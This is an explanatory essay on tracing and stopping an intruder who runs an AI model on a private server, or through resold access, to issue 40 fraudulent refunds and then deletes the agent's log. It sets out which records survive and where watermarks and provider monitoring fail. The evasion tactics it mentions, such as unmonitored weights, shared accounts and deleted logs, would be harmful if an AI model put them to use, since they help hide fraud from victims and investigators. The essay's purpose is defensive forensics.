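Suppose an intruder steals the shop's password for the payment system and has an open model request 40 refunds. The intruder has downloaded the model's weights and runs it on a private server, with no watermark and no monitor, so the model's developer never sees the requests. Afterwards, the intruder deletes the agent's log.

The payment provider would still have the times of the requests, the amounts, the cards that received the money, the password used and the network address the requests came from. If the intruder also entered the shop's server, it might contain new accounts, altered files or leftover programs. This evidence could be enough to reverse the refunds and close the route into the system.

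Forty requests at two-second intervals suggest software, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI was responsible, because a simple script could send them just as regularly. The attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre described use familiar methods, so the method doesn't show that an AI was involved either. Even proof that an AI had sent the requests wouldn't identify the person who ran it.

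The money may be easier to trace than the model, because someone has to control the cards that receive it. Network addresses are less dependable. OpenAI's agents sent some requests through other companies' services, so the addresses in a victim's log may belong to a bystander. If the intruder rented a server, its owner may have payment and connection records that the police could request.

Requests made through resold access still pass through the model provider's servers, so those servers are another possible source of evidence. The provider may be able to search for the shop's name or an exact command and find the account that sent it. But that account may belong to the reseller or to someone whose password was stolen, and many customers may share it. The reseller might be the only one who knows which customer sent the command, and an illegal business has little reason to keep that information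 or hand it over.

A watermark could help the victim identify which provider to ask. If the intruder used resold access to a supported Claude model and left behind a long message in ordinary prose, the police could ask Anthropic to test it. A positive result would give them a reason to request the account records. The test would not work on the 40 refund calls.

Often the victim won't know which provider to ask, or there won't be a provider. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had evidence that they could compare and connect. A victim of an unknown attacker has only its own evidence, unless a provider discovers the misuse and publishes details such as account names, network addresses and hashes of malicious files.

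The victim therefore needs to preserve its half before repairing the damage. Reinstalling the shop's server might remove the intruder but also erase the new accounts and leftover programs that another company could later recognise. A copy of the logs on a separate machine would survive even if the intruder or the repair erased the originals.

Stopping such an attack may be easier than tracing it. The National Cyber Security Centre judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The payment provider can limit refunds per hour whether a person, a script or an AI requests them. A backup would restore the deleted folder even if nobody found out who deleted it.
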